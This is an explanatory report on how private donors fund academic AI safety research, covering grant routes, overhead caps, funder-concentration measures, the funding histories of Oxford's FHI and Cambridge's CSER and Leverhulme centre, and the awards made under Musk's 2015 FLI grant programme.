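# Philanthropic funding of academic AI safety research and the dependence of institutes on individual donors

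## How does private money reach an AI safety researcher at a university?

Academic AI safety research is university work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Computer scientists study how a model arrives at its answers or test whether it pursues goals its developers never intended, while policy researchers study questions such as how governments could regulate the companies that build the most capable systems. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field's early money came largely from a few wealthy people, including the technology author James Martin, Jaan Tallinn (one of the engineers who built Skype), Elon Musk, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz with his wife, Cari Tuna.

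Funders define AI safety differently, so any total for "AI safety funding" depends on the definition used. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants and campaigns on the dangers of AI, limits its *Technical PhD Fellowships* to students who work on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or on technical ways to make one much less likely. Work on preventing crashes between self-driving cars does not qualify by itself. Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a broader remit. Its 2026 call for proposals covers technical research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from the most capable systems, whether or not those risks threaten humanity's survival.

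Private money goes to four kinds of recipient: institutes, professors' laboratories, doctoral students and postdocs. An institute has a director, its own staff and often its own offices, but it is usually legally part of its host university, which employs the staff and holds the money. A professor's laboratory is smaller, with a few students and junior researchers under one academic. Doctoral students can also win money directly. The Future of Life Institute pays tuition for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. A postdoc, a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate, gets $80,000 a year and the same $10,000 for research costs under the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The postdoc also needs a mentor at the host university who commits in writing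 to support the work, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a notice for applicants from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

### The path of one grant

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the donor Tallinn give $311,000 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a policy research group at the University of Oxford. Tallinn leaves much of the choice to others, through a process that the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes. Twelve evaluators stated how much good additional money would do for each applicant at each level of funding, and revised their figures as they talked to one another. Tallinn set how far he would defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The six evaluators on the main panel allocated nothing to the Oxford group. Nearly all of its recommended money came from a panel of three on fairness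 and from a computed average of all twelve evaluators. Tallinn had a veto, which the six main-panel evaluators did not, and the fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants if he found them too laborious to complete.

Moskovitz and Tuna give less directly, mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its staff investigate an application and then, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains, typically recommend that another body pay the grant. That body may be Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that legally owns the money but takes advice on where to send it. The paying body makes its own checks and can refuse, but in practice Coefficient Giving's staff make the decision, since more than 99% of recommended grants have gone through.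 The most likely exceptions involve a breach of a legal requirement or a country where the law prevents the grant.

Some funders give a lump sum to a regranting body, which picks the final recipients, as the Future of Life Institute did with Musk's gift of 2015. Others pay an intermediary to serve one university group. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that would use it largely to hire contractors and part-time staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) gives as the reason that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI has offered academics equipment, software, food, outside experts and an Uber account. In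 Tallinn's 2025 round BERI was also the receiving charity for $719,000 in support of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Sending money through BERI can avoid much of the university's administration, but it also adds BERI's managers to the people who can refuse a request.

If the money goes directly to the university, the university has to accept it, and first decides whether it is a gift or a grant. Under Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022), a grant rests on a formal agreement that typically includes a statement of work, a line-by-line budget, regular financial reports and a duty to return unspent money. (Stanford calls this a "sponsored project" because donors use the word "grant" loosely.) A gift comes from a donor who expects nothing significant in return. The university owes that donor little beyond progress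 reports and respect for any purpose the donor has set. The classification also determines which office handles the money, as it does at Michigan, according to that university's *What Is a Sponsored Project or Gift?*. At Stanford, the responsible office must verify the classification when it sets up an account, which can delay doubtful cases. Stanford also declines gifts that it cannot use as the donor intends.

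Universities also charge overhead for buildings, libraries and administration that serve many projects at once. Private funders cap this charge. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs, the costs of the project itself, so at most $10 of a $110 grant can go to overhead. Schmidt Sciences also has a 10% limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, another 2026 call for proposals, applies the same limit to Schmidt-funded projects.

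Under Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, a pilot policy in force since November 2025, the arts, sciences and engineering faculties accept a foundation's award only if they recover at least 15% for overhead. On a project with $1 million of direct costs, none of it for capital equipment, Coefficient Giving would pay $100,000 in overhead and Harvard would require $150,000. The professor has to cover the other $50,000, either by charging the grant for salary that Harvard would otherwise have paid or by using discretionary money. If neither is possible, the professor can ask for a waiver, and Harvard can decline the award if the waiver is refused. Harvard exempts fellowships for students and postdocs. The same faculties expect companies to pay 68.5% on most research, which gives some idea of how much of the real cost a foundation grant leaves the university to cover.

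A researcher may still be unable to spend a grant after the university approves it. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that administrators at the Oxford institute once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg worked there and does not claim to be unbiased, but the count is specific. A department also controls hiring, and can leave a post empty even when there is money to fund it.

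The money finally reaches the researcher as salary under an employment contract, usually for a fixed term set by the length of the grant. A delay in hiring can lose part of the grant, because most of Coefficient Giving's awards have a termination date by which the recipient must spend or formally commit the money, get an extension, or return the remainder. If a department takes a year to fill a post on a three-year grant, a third of the salary money will be unspent when the grant ends.

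### Restricted, general, soft and endowed money

Restricted money pays for a stated project or purpose, while general support pays for any of an institute's work. A gift can be restricted as narrowly as a grant. Coefficient Giving asks for unspent restricted money back, but not unspent general support. The type of funding can also affect what researchers study. Sandberg quotes a complaint from inside the Future of Humanity Institute that a lack of unrestricted funds forced its researchers to pursue academic grants and do less relevant work to get them.

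A grant labelled "general support" can still be restricted to one part of a university. In Tallinn's 2025 round, $170,000 for Cornell University was general support of one professor's laboratory, so the professor can decide how to use it but Cornell can't spend it elsewhere. Some funders also set conditions on researchers' later careers. Future of Life Institute fellows promise to give half of their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they take a job at a company that the institute considers to be racing towards human-level AI without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute's list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

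Nearly all the money described so far is soft money, temporary outside funding on which salaries depend. It can stop at short notice. For example, the Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has not said when it will resume.

An endowment is invested capital whose yearly return pays for a post or an institute indefinitely. The capital it takes is the yearly cost divided by the payout rate, the share of the fund that the university spends each year. For a post that costs $200,000 a year, at a payout of 4%:

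$200,000 ÷ 0.04 = $5,000,000

At a more cautious payout rate of 3% a year, endowing a post that costs $200,000 a year takes about $6.7 million. A donor could fund the same post for five years with a time-limited grant of $1 million, which partly explains why few people endow anything in a young field. The $34.33 million recommended in Tallinn's 2025 round, for organisations inside and outside universities, would have endowed about five such posts at the 3% rate.

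### Measuring dependence on a funder

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index, and the same sum works for an institute's income. Write each funder's share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index, H, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of an institute's income. It equals 1 for an institute with a single funder and 0.25 for one with four equal funders. If one funder provides 70% of the income and three others provide 10% each, H = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, here about 1.9. Although this institute has four funders, its income is about as concentrated as if it had two equal ones.

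If the 70% funder and one of the 10% funders spend the same person's money, the shares by donor are 80%, 10% and 10%. Counted this way, the index rises to 0.66 and the effective number falls to 1.5.

The index also doesn't measure how long an institute's money will last. Two institutes that each spend $2 million a year and have the 70-10-10-10 mix would both score 0.52, even if Institute A had $1 million secured and Institute B had $10 million. Their runway, the time they can pay staff from money already secured, would be six months at A and five years at B. If the main funder left, A's director would have to start warning staff almost at once, while B's director could run several rounds of applications first. A recommended grant may not be fully secured. Of the $101,000 that Tallinn's round recommended for an AI safety group at the University of Toronto, $51,000 was a matching pledge, which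 he pays only as the group raises money from other people.

### How private funders of science behave

*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) examines how private funders across science as a whole choose recipients and how long they keep funding them. It uses the tax forms of American non-profits from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants worth $208 billion. Towards the end of that period, private funders were giving universities and research institutions about $30 billion a year, roughly as much as the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, distributed. The comparison overstates philanthropic support for research, because donors earmark only 30 to 40% of what they give universities for research, and grants explicitly labelled as research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

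About 35% of grants and 49% of dollars went to recipients in the funder's own state, compared with around 5% if funders had ignored geography. For research grants alone, the shares were 24% of grants and 35% of dollars. Even 27 large foundations with a declared mission to advance science gave an average of 30% of their money in-state. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that closer professional and social ties with local researchers may be one cause. If so, a researcher's connections matter a good deal in getting funded, and would matter even more in a field with few funders.

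Funders also tended to keep giving to the same recipients. About 69% of grant relationships repeated a year later, compared with 8% in a randomised network. After two consecutive years the chance of another grant was over 80%, and after seven it was nearly 90%. These figures could rise even if no funder grew more loyal with time, because less committed funders drop out early. Funders that skip a year may also give in others. Of the 100 most likely donors to Harvard that gave nothing in 2019, 76 gave in some other year. The median change in the amount given was near zero even after seven years, so an institute whose salaries rise has to find the extra money elsewhere.

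In 2019, 372 foundations funded Harvard, and it could lose a dozen without much trouble. An institute with four funders is more vulnerable, and its four may not be independent of one another. In the tax data, two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times more likely than a random pair to share another. Funders with similar preferences may well leave together, in which case even an effective number of 1.9 funders overstates how diversified the funding is.

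It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI safety. The data cover only the 80% or so of American foundations that filed electronically, and they omit gifts from individuals and grants to organisations abroad. They therefore exclude James Martin's funding for Oxford, where one of the field's first institutes opened in 2005.

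## Who paid for the first institutes at Oxford and Cambridge?

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with enough money to employ a few people for three years. The money came from James Martin, an author who had grown rich in information technology. Martin gave Oxford over £70 million that year, then the largest gift in the university's history. It paid for the James Martin 21st Century School, now called the Oxford Martin School, which houses interdisciplinary research groups, and a small part of it went to FHI.

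According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom already had a postdoctoral post in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he heard about Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement (the use of technology to improve human abilities). Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which raises money from donors. FHI's staff used to tell a different story, in which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner and Bostrom persuaded him there and then. Ough has only second-hand accounts of that dinner, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Still, Bostrom had met Martin and was already at Oxford when Martin decided to give there. A researcher with the same ideas at another university would have had much less chance, which fits Shekhtman and colleagues' finding that funders across science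 favour recipients close to them.

Ordinary academic funders were unlikely to pay for FHI. According to Sandberg, they prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI started with none of these. Bostrom wanted philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on questions that had no settled method, such as how likely humanity is to destroy itself. FHI's early record supports Sandberg's account, because public money was available for the most conventional part of its work. Its first major project, ENHANCE, had funding from the European Union and ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI shared the work with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the project studied the ethics of human enhancement, which already had a place in academic philosophy.

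Martin also argued for the institute on his visits to Oxford and attended its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The School, which held his money, expected its research groups to explain how their findings could change anything in practice. It helped groups that could do so pay for work with governments.

### FHI's income up to 2016

Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of income over its first decade in a footnote to his history of the institute. The percentages in the table are shares of the four amounts' total, £4.16 million.

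| Source | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 31% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | 29% |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 22% |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million | 18% |

Sandberg rounds these to 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. He also mentions £225,000 that a private donor added to the School's second grant. It's unclear whether the £760,000 includes this donation, but counting it or not changes the shares by only a few points.

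With the rounded shares, the School adds 0.60² = 0.36 to the concentration index and Amlin adds 0.20² = 0.04, for a total of 0.40. The private donors add another 0.04 if one person gave the whole 20%, and almost nothing if many people gave small amounts. Sandberg describes "a small number" of them, and four equal donors, for example, would add 0.01. The index was therefore between 0.40 and 0.44, and the effective number of funders was between 2.3 and 2.5.

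FHI was more dependent in its early years than that average indicates. Until Amlin began paying in 2013, all the income in the table came from the Martin School, apart from any gifts from private individuals. The School's first £1.3 million had to cover the seven calendar years from 2006 to 2012. Spread evenly, that is about £186,000 a year, which is not much for a director, three researchers and an office. The second grant was worth about £400,000 a year.

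However, the 60-20-20 split seems to leave out public money. It adds up to 100% without ENHANCE or the grants that FHI's researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. If public grants from a single source had made up a fifth of a larger total, the other shares would shrink to 48%, 16% and 16%, and the index would fall to between 0.30 and 0.32. FHI was probably less dependent on the Martin School than Sandberg's percentages imply, although the School was very likely still its largest funder.

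### How a shortage of money shaped the work

In its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They had to produce papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money. Sandberg says they tried to deliver what ENHANCE required while protecting time for the questions they cared about. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so a candidate's work had to make sense to them as well as to Bostrom.

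Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been work done to satisfy grants, and that there was some concern inside FHI about its lack of focus. The FHI member who complained about having to chase academic grants also worried that private donors would see the less relevant work as a reason not to give. If they did, FHI would have even less unrestricted money and would have to rely more on grants.

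Amlin's money was for research on a specific problem. Insurers use mathematical models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and other catastrophes, and most of the industry relies on the same few models. If a widely used model is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at once. Amlin wanted to know whether this could bring down the insurance industry, as shared errors had damaged the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI's researchers studied the biases and incentives involved, and in 2015 they produced a method for scoring the risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute, which specialised in economics. Amlin's money, which made up a fifth of FHI's listed income over the decade, therefore paid for about four years of research that FHI would probably not have chosen.

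The Martin School's second grant was much less restrictive. It funded research on long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, a subject broad enough to include two very different lines of work. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used the programme to estimate which jobs machines might take over, and arrived at the widely quoted figure that 47% were at risk. Meanwhile, FHI was turning towards AI safety. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. No funder on Sandberg's list had asked for such research when FHI opened, but FHI could do it because Bostrom had some money that he could move to a new subject.

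A shortage of money only partly explains working conditions at FHI. Staff had temporary contracts and worked in what Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, calls an ugly office building, but they had no duty to teach. Sandberg defends the two- to three-year contracts as deliberate, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone and FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people. He guesses that about 30% of them were offered an extension. An institute with an endowment might also have chosen short contracts, but FHI depended on grants that lasted a few years each and could hardly have offered longer ones.

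Martin died in 2013, and the School's second grant ran out the following year. His death probably didn't cause this, since FHI had secured the grant in 2011 with an end date. Sandberg lists no third grant from the School. FHI lost its founding source of money at a good time, because *Superintelligence* was by then a bestseller and was attracting new donors, including Elon Musk.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre

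The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and Tallinn provided the first money. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes his donation as generous but gives no figure, so no concentration index can be calculated for the centre's early years.

Tallinn was closer to the work than Martin had been. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, an announcement by the centre's acting manager, explains that his gift would cover the cost of setting up and a first programme of lectures and workshops, which the manager would run for 6 to 12 months under the guidance of the three founders. Tallinn was one of those founders, so he would help supervise the programme he was paying for. He need not have overruled the other two, who were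 both eminent academics with reputations to protect, but CSER could not easily have treated him as an outsider.

Cambridge's contribution at this stage was to host CSER in an existing centre for research in the arts, humanities and social sciences, which also handled its logistics. FHI helped too, and considered CSER a high priority even though the two might compete for the same donors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, travelled between the two universities to get CSER started and became its founding executive director.

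More money came later from funders with close links to the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided over $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of this probably came from Tallinn again.

The Future of Life Institute recommended a further $1 million. Its support paid for a five-year post for CSER's next director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. The institute's grant summary, *University of Cambridge*, claims that CSER could not have recruited a director without the grant. Funders have an interest in making their grants sound decisive, but if the claim is roughly right, CSER still depended on an outside gift to fill its most important post after more than ten years at one of the world's richest universities.

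Connelly's five years would have lasted until the summer of 2028, but in May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff directory, *People*, listed Sonja Amadae as the director. Cambridge launched the institute in November 2023 as an umbrella body for CSER and two other centres. The directory listed 53 people, including administrative staff. Sharing a building and administrators probably makes each centre cheaper to run, but it also makes it harder for donors to see what a gift to one centre pays for.

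CSER was still hiring in 2026, and two of its advertisements show where it now gets support besides gifts. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a fixed-term post doing research and teaching on CSER's master's degree in global risk and resilience, which it describes as popular. Master's students pay fees, and although the university normally decides how much of that income a centre receives, the money doesn't depend on any donor's priorities. A centre that teaches a degree is also harder to close than one that only does research.

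The other post was for a researcher on a programme called Evidence Exchange, with a salary of £31,236 to £46,049 depending on experience. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, funded the programme. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) gives the programme's aim as finding new ways for civil servants and the public to get access to research. That could help CSER's work reach governments, but it isn't research on existential risk. As with FHI and ENHANCE almost twenty years earlier, public money was easier to get for a subject close to the one the centre was set up to study.

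### Ten years of Leverhulme money

The Leverhulme Trust is a charitable foundation founded in 1925 with money that the soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme left in his will. In December 2015 it awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a centre on the long-term opportunities and risks of AI. This centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in October 2016.

The trust awarded the grant through a competition. It had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, and chose four new centres from the applications. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) explained that staff at CSER had developed the Cambridge proposal. Tallinn's gift had therefore helped to pay for the people who won a much larger sum from a funder with no connection to him.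 It's impossible to say whether Cambridge would have applied without CSER, but few people at British universities were employed to think about the long-term effects of AI in 2015.

Price and the computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani led the new centre from Cambridge, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The grant came to £1 million a year across the four universities. Not all of it went to AI safety, because the centre has worked on the ethics and social effects of AI in general, with historians and literary scholars as well as computer scientists. Counting the whole £10 million as funding for academic AI safety research therefore overstates the total.

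If the ten years ran from the opening, they end in October 2026. Neither Cambridge nor the trust appears to have announced an extension or a replacement of similar size. But a recent appointment suggests that the centre isn't about to close. In the spring of 2026 Rachel Adams, the founder of a research organisation on AI governance, became its executive director. Stephen Cave stayed on as academic director while also serving as a co-director of the umbrella institute, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Universities rarely recruit a senior person from outside to run a centre with only six months left. The centre may have unspent money, other grants or a promise from Cambridge, or Adams's job may include finding the next funder.

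In June 2026 the University of Cambridge's page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* was inviting online donations. This is weak evidence that the centre needs money, because large universities ask for gifts to almost everything they do. The page names only Imperial and Berkeley as partners. Oxford is no longer listed, perhaps because FHI, which Bostrom ran, closed in 2024.

### A living donor, a company and an old trust

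Wealthy individuals paid first. Martin and Tallinn backed people with an unusual subject and few results, after personal contact rather than a formal competition. The Leverhulme Trust followed ten years after FHI opened, when the field already had books, conferences and two institutes. Sandberg's view that academic funders avoid such subjects was therefore more accurate in 2005 than in 2015, although in 2015 the trust was still funding a broad study of AI rather than a centre on human extinction.

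The trust made the longest commitment, giving the Leverhulme Centre ten years of core funding from the start. FHI received £2.5 million from the Martin School over nine years, but in instalments, and in 2006 it could not have known that it would get the later ones. On core funding alone, the Centre's concentration index was 1, far worse than FHI's 0.40 to 0.44. Yet in 2016 the Centre's director could plan for a decade, while FHI in its early years had funding for about three years at best. An institute that wants to hire good people may be safer with one funder that has signed a ten-year agreement than with four that decide each year.

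Sandberg similarly concludes from FHI's experience that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large amount. Amlin's contract was for a few years and covered one question, and the relationship had little reason to continue once the company had its answer. Companies can still help an institute cover a funding gap. Amlin was paying FHI in 2015, after the Martin School's second grant had ended and before FHI's largest donations arrived.

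Unlike Martin's School or the Leverhulme Trust, Tallinn can change his mind from one year to the next. He can also respond quickly when a centre is in trouble, or support an idea that a committee would reject. The Leverhulme Trust's founder died a century ago, so its funding doesn't depend on one person's interest, but its trustees may prefer to put their next £10 million into a different field. By the time the trustees chose Cambridge in December 2015, researchers at both universities had won grants from a gift that Musk, another living donor, had made that January.

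## What did Elon Musk's 2015 gift pay for?

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI set aside $6 million of it for a grant competition that spring, which led to 37 awards, mostly to people at universities. Open Philanthropy, which also contributed money, considered these the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

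The pledge followed a three-day conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico at the start of the year. Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, paid for it alone, and CSER helped to organise it. The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter, signed by more than 8,600 people, calling for work on safe AI. Musk attended and was already an adviser to CSER (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme*, 2015). He said he gave because of the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

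The conference cost very little by comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports spending of $2.9 million that year, with 5% going to conferences, mainly this one. That is about $145,000, although FLI may have paid some of the bills in 2014. Musk might have given anyway, but a small gift from another donor seems to have helped FLI win his far larger one, much as Tallinn's money for CSER helped Cambridge win the Leverhulme grant.

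### How the competition worked

FLI published its call for proposals a week after Musk's pledge. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, and those FLI invited to continue had until 17 May to send a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a new centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July and planned to make the first payments on 1 September, according to Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016).

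The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded research that only made AI more capable. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) reports that Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher who managed the grants for FLI, compared the difference to a nuclear power station, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Applicants could still propose work as varied as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, the law on self-driving cars, and forecasts of the job market. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time, but did not require a link to human extinction, as it now does for its doctoral fellowships.

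Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied, and together they asked for $105 million. About one in eight won an award.

FLI made recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity in California. The fund checked each recipient and paid the university, which then released the money to the researcher. Musk did not pay the winners himself, and the published rules gave him no part in choosing them. The headline of the University of Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), suggests a direct gift, but the text correctly names FLI as the source of the grant and credits both Musk and Open Philanthropy with funding it.

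Each multi-year award was formally a series of one-year grants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee would read each project's annual report and could increase, reduce or end its funding. A professor who won $200,000 over three years could therefore count on only about a year of that money at a time, which made it harder to promise a student or postdoc a longer contract. Open Philanthropy later concluded, based partly on what winners said, that true multi-year grants would have made hiring and planning easier.

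### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Musk had capped his contribution to the first round at $6 million. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. It settled on $1,186,000 at the panel's final meeting in late June because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

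Musk had also required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects difficult to fund. If the panel had chosen $300,000 of one-year projects and spent the other $1.7 million a year on three-year projects, FLI would have had $300,000 left over in both the second and third years, and would have given out only $5.4 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could cover the short projects. Lempel also helped about ten applicants spread their budgets over three years.

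Open Philanthropy praised the proposals as a whole but kept the rejected ones confidential. According to its write-up, staff who read the first-round proposals found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, had implied. FLI had a reason to present the applications favourably, because it was advising Open Philanthropy on them while also asking it for money. If $1,186,000 was enough for all the strongest proposals, most of the $98 million or so that FLI turned down was probably for work that the panel rated lower. The $105 million total is therefore a poor measure of how much good research lacked money in 2015.

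FLI told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and several applicants complained to Open Philanthropy that such a small grant was hardly worth a long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds and never reached the final meeting. Open Philanthropy didn't find out why, but it suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small was one reason so few winning projects involved deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Only one of the 37 winning projects mentions a deep network in its title.

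Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money and had some say in the selection. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of them won awards. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that those four would probably have failed at the first stage without him.

Many of the people involved knew each other, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a copy of the write-up from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to add money, had worked at FHI and was a friend of Dewey's. Five applicants had links to FHI, and another was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Outside experts reviewed every full proposal, and nothing in the write-up suggests that a weak one was funded because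 of friendship. Still, it would have been hard in 2015 to find a knowledgeable reviewer who didn't know some of the applicants.

### The 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published several totals for the programme. The title of its *$11M AI safety research program launched* appears to combine Musk's full $10 million with Open Philanthropy's grant. The annual report gives $7.1 million for the 37 awards, but the amounts it lists add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million is close to the $7.186 million that the two funders made available, and it may include costs other than the awards. FLI's current summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. This is less than the sum of the listed amounts, possibly because the list shows what FLI recommended in July 2015 and some projects later lost part of their funding.

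If all of Open Philanthropy's grant went to the listed awards, about $5.5 million came from Musk. The tables below use the recommended amounts.

| Field | Awards | Smallest | Largest | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $20,000 | $342,727 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Oxford–Cambridge policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Other policy, law, ethics, economics and strategy | 7 | $49,310 | $136,918 | $724,190 | 11% |
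| Conferences and education | 4 | $69,000 | $180,000 | $448,807 | 7% |

Some projects could fit more than one field. For example, the technical group includes a Duke University project on building moral judgement into AI, which combined computer science with philosophy and psychology. FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 35% on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Computer science got more than expected, and education got less than half its expected share.

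| Recipient | Under $100,000 | $100,000 to $199,999 | $200,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | 1 | 2 | $1,852,212 |
| Stanford | 2 | 1 | 2 | $770,341 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0 | 0 | 2 | $400,000 |
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 1 | $392,727 |
| Cambridge | 2 | 0 | 0 | $86,750 |
| 15 other universities and IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory | 4 | 6 | 6 | $2,452,313 |
| Independent non-profits | 3 | 3 | 1 | $750,487 |

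Oxford's total includes all the funding for the joint centre, some of which was for Cambridge. Excluding the centre, Stanford received more than twice as much as Oxford. Universities and IDSIA together received 89% of all the money, which reached 20 universities. Oxford and Cambridge had institutes for studying existential risk before 2015, but most of the other 18 had nothing comparable.

The median award was $125,000. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when AI might match human abilities. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) explained that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

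### What five of the projects set out to do

Stuart Russell at Berkeley won the largest project award, $342,727, for research on how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a flaw in existing methods for doing this, which assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. A system using these methods would conclude that someone who procrastinated didn't want to finish the work. Evans planned to develop algorithms that allowed for people's mistakes, and to test them by comparing their conclusions with people's own accounts of their preferences.

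A year later, Open Philanthropy gave Russell $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2016). That was 16 times his FLI award. Russell was already one of the best-known computer scientists in the field and might well have won this grant without the earlier one. But the competition gave Open Philanthropy's staff a chance to read his proposal, and they identified it as one of several promising approaches to learning human values.

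Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then the president of the main American association for AI research, received $200,000. AI systems can usually handle uncertainty that their designers expected, but they often fail without warning in situations nobody foresaw. Dietterich wanted a system to notice when a situation was unfamiliar, rule out unsafe actions first, and ask a person for help. He stayed at Oregon State and continued to publish on how AI systems can detect unfamiliar inputs. He had worked on detecting anomalies before 2015, so it's hard to tell how much the grant changed his research.

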